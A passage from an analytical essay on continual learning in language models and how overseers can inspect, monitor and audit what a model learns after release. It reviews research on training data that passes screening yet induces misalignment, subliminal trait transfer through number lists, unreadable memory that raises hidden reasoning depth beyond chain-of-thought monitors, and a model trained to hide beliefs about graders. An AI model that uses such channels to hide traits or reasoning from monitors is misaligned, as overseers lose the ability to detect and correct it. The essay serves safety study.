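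To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on *K* tasks in turn and test it on all of them after each stage. If *R*ᵢ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, the usual score is

BWT = (1 / (*K* − 1)) Σₖ (*R*_K,ₖ − *R*ₖ,ₖ), summed over *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

For each earlier task, this measure subtracts the model's accuracy just after learning the task from its accuracy at the end. An assistant that scored 80% on queries just after learning them and 45% after two more tasks contributes −35 points.

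Harrington and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. The model forgot the most with GEPA, which rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. GEPA's prompt raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. GEPA selects new prompts only by their scores on the current task, so nothing stops it from dropping the prompt's advice about finance.

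Forgetting can happen with both text and weights, but it is much easier to repair in text. A company can keep the finance version of the prompt and load it for finance questions. Going back to the finance version of the weights means losing what the model has since learned about biology.

One way to limit forgetting when updating the weights is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Another is to restrict the update to a small part of the model, as LoRA does. A third is to keep the model's outputs close to those of its previous version. Harrington and colleagues tested a variant of self-distillation called SDFT, in which training on the new task also pulls the model towards the probabilities that its previous version gave. Of the eight methods, only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

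The anchor becomes a problem when the old answer is no longer true. The same researchers tested the model on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and on facts that had stayed the same. They scored answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. SDFT incorporated the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA incorporated the changes best, by writing them into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO gained only 1.6 points on average, but it was the only weight-update method whose scores on old and new facts did not move in opposite directions.

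Yet GRPO's accuracy dropped on the company filings, where the link between text and share price is weak, because noisy rewards reinforce wrong answers. Feedback from employees is noisy too, and a single company with a private query language can't average out the noise over billions of tokens as Cursor can. All these results come from one small model answering without extended reasoning, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models. I would rely more on the pattern that methods that protect old knowledge tend to make it harder to correct.

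### From a readable file to a weight change

The boundary between text and weights is less firm than it sounds, because several methods turn one into the other. *Context distillation* starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher has the skill file *c* in its context, and the student does not. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this quantity small:

KL( *p*(· | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*_θ(· | *x*) )

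KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next piece of text are from the teacher's. Suppose the file has a rule that queries must match customers to orders by account number, never by name. The model picks the account number 95% of the time with the file and 30% without it. Training pushes the 30% towards 95%. When the student and teacher match across enough questions, the company can delete the file and free the context for other things.

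Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that did not exist, the engineers inserted a hint at that point in the record that listed the available tools. The hint lowered the teacher's probability for the wrong tool, and training adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's for that turn only. Ordinary rewards do little to correct such a mistake, because one bad call among hundreds hardly changes the final score. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and to how the model communicates.

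A trained memory cache is halfway between putting a file in the model's context and changing the model's weights. When a model reads a file, each attention layer computes keys and values that the model uses to process later text. A method called Cartridges trains a compact set of keys and values directly, until the model answers much as if the file were in its context. The software then loads this set in place of the file, and the model's own weights stay frozen. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI described another method, Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network takes in a document and immediately produces a LoRA add-on for it, with no separate training run.

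In the skill file, the rule about account numbers is one line that the database manager can read and delete. In a trained cache, the rule is spread over thousands of numbers along with every other rule, so the manager can remove it only by unloading the whole cache. The same is true of an add-on, and unloading one that holds six months of lessons removes them all. If the rule is in the main weights, the manager has nothing separate to unload.

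A careful company would keep the original file, so people could still read what the company meant to teach, but not what the student model learned. The student might have missed an exception the file made for closed accounts, or copied a habit of the teacher's that the file doesn't mention. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes the related point that a filter can check what a system retained if the system stores its lessons as text, but otherwise can check only what the system was shown. When a model learns from user rewards, there isn't even a source file, because nobody put the lesson into words.

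Trained caches make it hard to write a simple safety rule based on whether a model's weights have changed. When a system learns through memory notes, unchanged weights are a fair guide to whether people can read what it has learned. Training a cache also leaves the weights unchanged, but people can't tell from this whether what the system has learned is readable.

### What is in commercial use

At the end of 2026, commercial assistants usually learn after release through stored text. ChatGPT and Claude both save memories, and coding agents load instruction files that users and agents write. *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to Anthropic's service, dates the public test version of the service's agent memory to 23 April. A feature called dreaming followed as a research preview on 6 May, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its announcement at a developer conference.

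Cursor's updates are the clearest commercial case of learning in the weights, but the model does not change as you talk to it. Every customer uses a fixed model between releases, and each new version has to pass tests first. Cursor still follows the usual order of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, but does it all in five hours. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk about Composer, cautions that the company's reliance on signals from agent use does not establish that it trains on every customer's interactions.

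Some start-ups want to go further. Engram, for example, describes its models on its website as "always training", a phrase its founders discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. The phrase describes the company's direction but doesn't specify how much of the learning reaches the weights of a product in use. At least one company, Cursor, uses context distillation commercially as a training technique. Trained caches, test-time training and weights that keep changing separately for each user appear to be mainly research so far.

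### Whether stored text is enough

If a system can store most of what it needs to learn at work as text, companies have little reason to update its weights after release, and people can still read what it has learned. Otherwise, competition will push companies towards weight updates, regardless of how much this weakens oversight.

HunterJay thinks text can handle most of this learning. If half of a million-token context is reserved for the current task, an assistant that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each would fill the other half in 50 days. That estimate is pessimistic, since most notes can simply point to documents on disk. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last well over a year. By then the developer will have released a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. A company that customised the model's weights instead would have to repeat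 the training for every new release.

HunterJay distinguishes having the right information, which notes supply, from being more intelligent, which comes with each new model. HunterJay claims that jobs rarely need more than these two things, and that notes have worked poorly mainly because earlier models were bad at writing and using them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misses what learning is. Byrnes's standard is a person after twenty years in a new career, or AlphaZero, a game-playing program, after a million games against itself. Such learners acquire new concepts and then build more concepts on them. As a test, Byrnes proposes training a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

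This is because the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. If none of this is in the weights, the model has to build up all these concepts within those layers, and do so again for every token. Weeks of study change a student's brain and make the next page easier, but reading doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to start over with each page.

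Critics reply that the model can write down what it has worked out. A conclusion reached in the last layer becomes text that the first layer can read at the next step, so there is no limit to how deep the reasoning can go. Reinforcement learning might even teach a model to write the kind of explanation it can absorb most easily. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook is good enough to teach eigenvectors in one pass. The disagreement depends on whether a good enough explanation exists, and neither side has shown that it does or doesn't. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

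Byrnes also expects that a group of language models could not come up with useful new concepts and get them into its weights, even if it trained on its own output. On this view, open-ended learning needs both weights that change and a different learning algorithm.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to over ordinary work. A private query language is mostly new syntax for old ideas, and nothing in Byrnes's argument implies that a skill file would fail there. Harrington and colleagues' findings are more of a problem for HunterJay, because they concluded that prompt-based methods were insufficient in most of their settings. But HunterJay's case depends on models getting better at using notes, and an 8-billion-weight model is a poor test of that. The setting closest to office work involved chains of dependent steps in an email program. There, a playbook raised a larger model's success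 rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

The long mathematical projects of 2026 are a much harder test. In August, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's announcement, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the project's record outside the model. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents consulted the tree to choose what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions of each theorem to find results they could reuse.

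The agents produced about six billion tokens. Split among a hundred agents, that would be sixty million each, far beyond HunterJay's million-token context, so what they learned had to be stored elsewhere. They also corrected one another in writing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that on the third day, one agent dropped its planned route to a result because another had found a false assumption in it.

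Anthropic does not say whether any weights changed during those eleven days. It describes one general-purpose research model and an external record, and mentions no training, so the weights probably stayed fixed. If so, this is the best evidence yet for HunterJay's position, because a frozen model with a well-organised store carried out a project that people had expected to take years, while the same kind of model had struggled with a worse store.

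The proof is weaker evidence against Byrnes because it followed a published argument in a field the model presumably knew from its training data. The agents also got feedback from Lean at every step on whether they were right. Byrnes raises this objection to computer-checked mathematics in general, because people developed whole fields without such feedback.

The work on prime numbers is harder for Byrnes to dismiss, because it was new. In August a research version of Claude made progress on a question about how the primes are distributed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told *Scientific American* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. The model had been asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Anthropic calls the August result an unintended by-product of that request. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis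 in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who steered the work towards a promising analogy and then watched Claude supply dozens of surprising steps.

One of Byrnes's supporting arguments was that mathematicians had not seen language models produce useful new conceptual frames. That argument no longer holds up well. But the main claim still stands, because the proof combines tools that number theorists already had, such as Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, and Byrnes allows that models can combine known concepts in new ways. Inventing a field and then working in it for years is different, and no run in 2026 lasted long enough for a model to try it.

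Alpöge's timeline also runs for six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and the quoted account doesn't mention weights, so the model at the end may not have been the same as the one at the start. Anthropic could settle this by publishing which version did which part of the work, and whether any version had trained on results from earlier weeks.

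## What overseers can see and stop while a skill is being learned

Outsiders can only guess whether any weights changed during those six weeks, but a company that runs a learning system can inspect a lesson before the system keeps it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three occasions for oversight: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. Learning on the job adds a fourth, when the system keeps what it has learned.

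### Where someone can step in

Suppose an employee in a hurry accepts a query that matches customers to orders by name instead of account number. The query works only because no two customers that day share a name. How easily someone can stop the assistant from learning this mistake depends on the way it learns.

If the query is in a training set, the developer can search the whole dataset, remove the query, add correct examples, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. The developer can do all this without keeping a customer waiting.

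If the query is among the examples in a prompt, a filter can scan the prompt before the model reads it, and a monitor can check each query the assistant writes. These checks have to be quick, but a mistake they miss lasts only until the session ends.

A saved note gives overseers more chances to step in. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and a company can put a check at each step. The database manager can reject the line "match customers by name" before the assistant saves it, find it in a later review, or have the software keep it out of the assistant's context. The manager also has less to read, because the line is all that the assistant kept from a long session.

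When a model learns on the job through weight updates, a filter can screen the accepted queries before training, and testers can try the new weights before customers get them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests also having the learning algorithm withhold each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it. According to the essay, this should reduce the model's ability only slightly. But the examples arrive one at a time, which makes patterns harder to recognise than in a complete dataset. Researchers can inspect the weights after training, but far less reliably than they can read a note, so oversight depends heavily on screening the data.

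### Training data that passes every check

Overseers who screen training examples assume that acceptable examples produce an acceptable model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* by fine-tuning four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on examples that were each appropriate in their own setting.

One set of 1,000 examples concerned farming and animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. Another contained recommendations to keep or share data where that is good practice, as in research. A third described dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping from high cliffs. The researchers used a judging model to check all the examples and removed those it flagged as misaligned, generally less than 1%. They then asked the trained models about fairness between men and women, users' private data,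 and people's physical safety. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across models.

| Questions about | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety (two Qwen models) | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety (two Llama models) | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this *context confusion*. A reviewer could have read every farming example and found nothing to reject. General safety tests would have missed the problem too, since no trained model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on a standard set of questions for emergent misalignment.

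This seems to happen because the model represents the two kinds of question similarly. If a question produces the internal vector *h*, and training changes a weight matrix by Δ*W*, the layer's output changes by *h*Δ*W*. Questions with similar vectors therefore get similar changes, even if one is about cattle and the other about job applicants. The researchers tested this explanation by making the model represent the training questions less like the test questions during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases, though the models learned the training examples somewhat less well.

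The usual remedy, mixing general safety examples into the training data, did not reliably help here, even with four times as many safety examples as farming or research ones. For privacy, 50 good examples about users' data were enough to bring misalignment back to its original level. Putting good examples from the affected subject into the prompt also worked, nearly removing the problem in all but one case. An instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results. To use the remedies that work, someone has to know which subject is at risk, and they can't tell that from the training data.

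The researchers built their test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates in the table are probably higher than a company would see by accident. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above where they started. The effect also appeared with Dolly, an existing public dataset. The researchers picked 391 harmless Dolly questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse on questions about fairness between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

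The results from Bakman and colleagues show that checking training examples one by one cannot replace testing the model afterwards. The team taught the behaviour only by fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the same examples in a prompt would cause the same confusion.

### Lessons hidden in meaningless data

A reviewer who knows about context confusion can at least guess which subjects resemble the training data, but there is no such clue in the data for *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and use the rest to train a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction. After training, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often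 than before.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found that the effect can be very large. After a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, it named Trump in about 78% of its answers. A control student, whose teacher had no such instruction, did so in 0.06%. Students of teachers with a favourite politician also became less likely to refuse to name one, so the numbers had weakened a refusal as well as passing on a preference. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5.

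Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters a little, so the training elicited an existing skill, but nobody could have told from the data which skill that would be. Checking the data for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals, and their preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points.

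Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity *h* in much the same direction for every request *x*. The average shift is

*v* = average over *x* of [ *h*(instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral text, *x*) ]

Adding *v* to the model's activity makes it favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The change in the numbers has no meaning and is specific to that model. By learning to imitate those numbers, the student learns to add something close to *v* to its own activity, so it starts to favour owls too. When the researchers removed *v* from the teacher while it wrote the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Other models represent the same ideas differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between unrelated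 models.

The effect varies between models. In tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral-8B showed almost none, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants after learning from a teacher model that favored them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the effect fragile because it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, though training all the weights does pass on the trait with a well-chosen learning rate and far more examples. They also found that the trait largely vanished when the standing instructions at the top of the prompt differed between training and testing. A company should therefore test its assistant with the standing instructions it uses in deployment.

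The main condition for subliminal learning is that teacher and student start from the same model. Learning after release often meets this condition, as in context distillation or training an assistant on queries it wrote itself. If a stray instruction was in the context when the assistant wrote those queries, it could influence the weights through examples that never mention it.

Better screening may catch some of this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly stopped the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks hidden traits without harming task performance, even when no one knows in advance what the trait is. *Verbalizing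 Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to put the hidden trait into words that a reviewer could read. Until such methods are routine, a company should record which model wrote each training example and what was in the model's context at the time.

### What a monitor gains from readable notes

Monitors of AI agents usually read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that notes in plain language would also show them everything the agent has retained. For example, an assistant that already has a rule about matching customers by name may not mention it in its reasoning, but a monitor that reads the notes can find the rule before the assistant writes another faulty query.

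However, a note may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour. It can be wrong from the start. *ConMem* (2026) describes assistants that attribute a statement to the wrong person or infer too much from what a user said. They can also misuse a sound note, for instance by relying on it when it is out of date or applying it in the wrong setting.

The note may also have no effect on what the agent does. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports that on one test, the top five search results from mem0, a widely used memory system, contained only about half of the relevant memories (a recall of 0.5 to 0.6). The paper argues that even when the right note is in the context, agents don't follow it reliably over long sessions. It recommends checking whether their behaviour matches the notes.

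The agent may also use the note in a way no reader would expect. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, describes a prompt that told a model to love a particular number. With this prompt, the probability that the model would name a certain animal as its favourite rose from 1% to 93%. This is only one result on a poster, but it suggests that readable text can have hidden effects too. Because the prompt named the number, the result doesn't show whether reading a teacher's number lists would have the same effect as training on them.

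Researchers have begun to call this problem *memory faithfulness*, meaning whether an agent's stored text reflects what drives its behaviour. One way to test a note is to remove or change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. AgentScript came close to this by rewriting a single skill in a pack. Such a test can show that a note has some influence, but not that the notes are complete, because the agent may also be acting on something in its weights. For example, a student model that picked up a preference for owls from numbers has no note about owls.

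A bad note is a good reason to step in, but clean notes are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Notes are still useful to a monitor, as long as it also watches what the agent does.

### When the memory is unreadable

The form of the memory also affects how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain why this text is worth monitoring in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. An ordinary transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it down, so a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, has to pass through text.

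Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest calculation a system can do without passing through something readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the model's internal vectors, *S* the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Logarithms appear because a circuit can add *n* numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Writing more reasoning or saving notes as text doesn't increase the depth, because every step still passes through words that a monitor can read.

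Suppose the assistant stores its internal activity instead of text, and can read and rewrite this store without producing text. Each result can feed into the next hidden calculation. If the assistant updates the store in one pass per task, ten tasks a day for 50 days form a chain of 500 passes, with a depth of about 2.5 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and its context no longer limit this depth, since the chain can grow each time someone uses the system. A monitor reading today's chain of thought might see only the end of reasoning that began weeks ago. However, depth measures how much hidden reasoning is possible, and a system may do little of it.

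The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many words at once and refines them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret the state it passes between drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

By this measure, changing the weights is not always a problem. Sheffield and colleagues count test-time training toward hidden depth because it happens in the middle of an answer, but they don't count training between sessions, which they regard as separate from the model's reasoning. So Cursor's updates every few hours would not add hidden depth, but an unreadable memory attached to a frozen model would. Keeping memory readable therefore matters more for this kind of monitoring than keeping the weights fixed.

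Low depth does not guarantee that a chain of thought is informative. Reinforcement learning can garble the text without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, although OpenAI's chief scientist puts its depth at less than twice that of GPT-4. They think a change in architecture could plausibly have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

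The trained caches that can replace a skill file are a less worrying kind of unreadable memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that such a cache may still correspond to a particular text. If the company builds every cache from a file that people have read, hidden reasoning cannot build up from one cache to the next. That protection would disappear if the system began making new caches from its own internal activity.

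## Finding a learned skill afterwards and tracing its source

Sometimes nobody catches a bad lesson in time. Suppose the assistant confuses two customers who share a name and deletes the wrong customer's orders. The company calls in an auditor to find out what the assistant has learned about matching customers and where it learned this.

If the lesson is in a skill file, the company's records may answer the second question. With every version of the file and a log of every session, the auditor can find the day the line "match customers by name" first appeared and the employee who accepted the query behind it. But the auditor would need an experiment to establish that the line caused the deletion, because the assistant might match by name even without the line.

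### Deleting a note to see what it did

A deletion test removes a piece of stored text, repeats the same tasks and compares the results. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on coding assistants that controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers set no task. Every hour the software reset the island and the assistant's context, so only the assistant's files carried over.

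After 30 hours, the researchers gave the same four timed goals to 13 of these agents and 13 fresh agents with empty files. The weights were identical, so any difference had to come from the files. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh ones.

One agent had written a note that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers of five cubes each. With the note, the agent built six such towers on average. After the researchers erased every mention of the technique, it built two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change.

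Erasing a note can also improve an agent's performance. Another agent had wrongly written that cubes stack reliably only when thrown, and it built taller towers once that claim was erased. A third had discovered that a throw in mid-jump goes much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the highest point, but it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. An auditor who tested only one of these goals would have misjudged the note's effect.

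Full transcripts also helped show where a mistake came from. An agent had concluded that the ring flies farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator has no aerodynamics. Cloos and colleagues traced the mistake to a comparison of throws that weren't alike.

### When deletion gives the wrong answer

The comparison works only if nothing else changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent with its written memory, without it, and with the raw records of its earlier work instead. The last test shows whether writing the lesson down added anything to the evidence it came from. It can also help show whether a deletion is complete, because deleting the line from the skill file won't remove the lesson if the assistant can work out the rule again from old session logs.

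Notes can also interact. Suppose two notes, *A* and *B*, both tell the assistant to match customers by name. It does so in 40% of queries with both notes, 40% with either one alone, and 5% with neither. Deleting one note changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time will clear them both. Writing *S* for the rate with a given set of notes, the interaction is

[*S*(*A*, *B*) − *S*(*B*)] − [*S*(*A*) − *S*(none)] = (40 − 40) − (40 − 5) = −35 points

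A result other than zero means that the effect of one note depends on the other. In the opposite case, two notes do harm only together, so deleting either one fixes the problem and each looks like the sole cause. To rule out all such cases, the auditor would have to test every combination of notes, which for 20 notes means more than a million tests. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures what skill files add to an agent, tests its skill settings in combination with its memory settings, but on only four tasks.

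A skill may also survive deletion because the model never needed the file. On one of the island goals, building the tallest possible tower, experienced and fresh agents scored about the same. The fresh agents may have worked out how to stack cubes within the hour. A deletion test measures what a file adds to a particular model. If deleting a file changes nothing, the auditor should also test a copy with no files, and keep the test too short for the copy to relearn the skill.

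### What a model takes from examples in a prompt

When a model learns a skill from examples in its prompt, the source is easy to find if someone kept the prompt. It is harder to tell which rule the model inferred from the examples, since a dozen worked queries may fit several rules.

One way to find a learned skill uses *task vectors*. A researcher gives a model the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" and saves its internal activity at the last arrow as a vector. The researcher then inserts that vector while the model reads "Kenya →" with no examples. If the model answers "Nairobi", the vector carried the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) explains that a *function vector* does the same job but comes from a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is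 a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

An auditor can use this as a deletion test in reverse, removing the examples and keeping only the vector that summarizes them. If the vector from a dozen worked queries makes the assistant match customers by name, the assistant learned that rule from the examples, even if none of them states it.

Researchers also hope to use task vectors to tell whether the examples taught the model something or only reminded it of a task it already knew. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) builds on this distinction. But *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) says that the precise meaning and validity of task vectors remain unclear.

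The method can also miss a learned skill, so a model may have learned a rule even if an auditor finds no vector for it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that inserting a task vector recovers only part of what the examples achieve. Usable vectors tend to form only at certain points in the text, such as the colon before an answer, and *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that attempts to use function vectors on Gemma 3 failed entirely.

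### Comparing a model before and after training

If the lesson is in the weights, there is no line to delete. An auditor who has the model from before and after training can compare the two, which researchers call *model diffing*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the training. They recorded the activity *h* in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference:

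δⱼ = average over texts of [ *h*ⱼ(after) − *h*ⱼ(before) ]

To describe δ in words, they inserted it into a short prompt and looked at which words the model predicted next. They also added an amplified δ to the model's activity while it answered everyday requests. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning. Its predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with δ amplified, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

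The researchers tried this on 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. An AI investigator that saw the results and could ask both versions five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The investigator with the results also got the details largely right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

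Minder and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own result. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring text about cakes, whatever it is reading. When they cancelled the change along δ, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in even a tenth as much ordinary text as training documents made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts, the investigators no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training left almost no trace.

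So the 91% applies to training on a single subject, and a company that trains an assistant on varied office work should expect much less. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recover some of the loss. Their method compares the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token *v* after a text *x*:

Δᵥ(*x*) = scoreᵥ(*x*, after) − scoreᵥ(*x*, before)

The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then finds which tokens appear on the most lists. A token can appear on these lists even if the model would still rarely write it. The method found more relevant tokens than δ did at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training data.

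Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, a model with 52 false beliefs about what automatic graders prefer that had been further trained to hide them. One belief was that graders like recipes to include chocolate. The method found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list would learn little from "chocolate" beyond where to start asking questions.

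### Getting a model to describe its own training

It would be easier if the model could report what it had learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, showed on a small scale that models can learn to do this. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the idea. They trained many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. The auditor attaches the same add-on to a new model and asks the model whether it does anything unusual.

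In the model with 52 hidden beliefs, the add-on revealed 16, but the model's reports never included the aim that connected them, to score well with graders. The add-on also works less well on behaviours the model had before the add-on was trained. For two such behaviours, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

In a harder test, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026, *Imprint Reader*) loaded a weight update into a model trained to read such updates and asked it what had changed, without hinting at the subject. Given 100 attempts per update, the model produced at least one correct description for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. The team had kept only updates that successfully taught the intended fact or behaviour, so the failures were in reading the updates.

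### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

To establish exactly what taught a behaviour, an auditor would retrain the model without the suspect example and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that repeated retraining is infeasible even for moderately sized models. Influence functions instead estimate the result without retraining.

The learner with a single weight *w* shows how. Train it on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and a faulty pair, (1, 3), until the error stops falling, and *w* settles at 13/6, or about 2.17. Retraining without the faulty pair would give exactly 2. The influence estimate needs only the trained weight:

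*w* without pair *i* ≈ *w* + *g*ᵢ / *H*

Here *g*ᵢ is the slope of that pair's error at the trained weight, and *H* measures how sharply the total error curves. The slope is (2.17 − 3) × 1 = −0.83 and the curvature is 1² + 2² + 1² = 6, so the estimate is 2.17 − 0.14 = 2.03.

In a model with 8 billion weights, *H* is a table with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a slope for each training example, and usually another for each output they want to explain. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) says that calculating even one slope per user query is prohibitive in large models, and proposes replacing that calculation with two ordinary runs of the model.

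The estimates can also be inaccurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. The standard methods also explain one output at a time. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) say in *Concept Influence* that this can favour examples with similar wording over examples with similar meaning. An auditor who asks about the deleted orders might get back every query that contains the word "delete". Kowal and colleagues instead trace a concept inside the model. A simplified version of their method was more than ten times faster than the standard methods and did about as well in tests on emergent misalignment.

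The safest way to use data attribution is to shortlist training examples, then retrain the model without them to check the shortlist. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) follows this principle by tracing internal parts of a model to training data, then changing that data to see whether those parts change too. Even a correct attribution may not explain much, since for a preference learned from number lists it would only point to those numbers.

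### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

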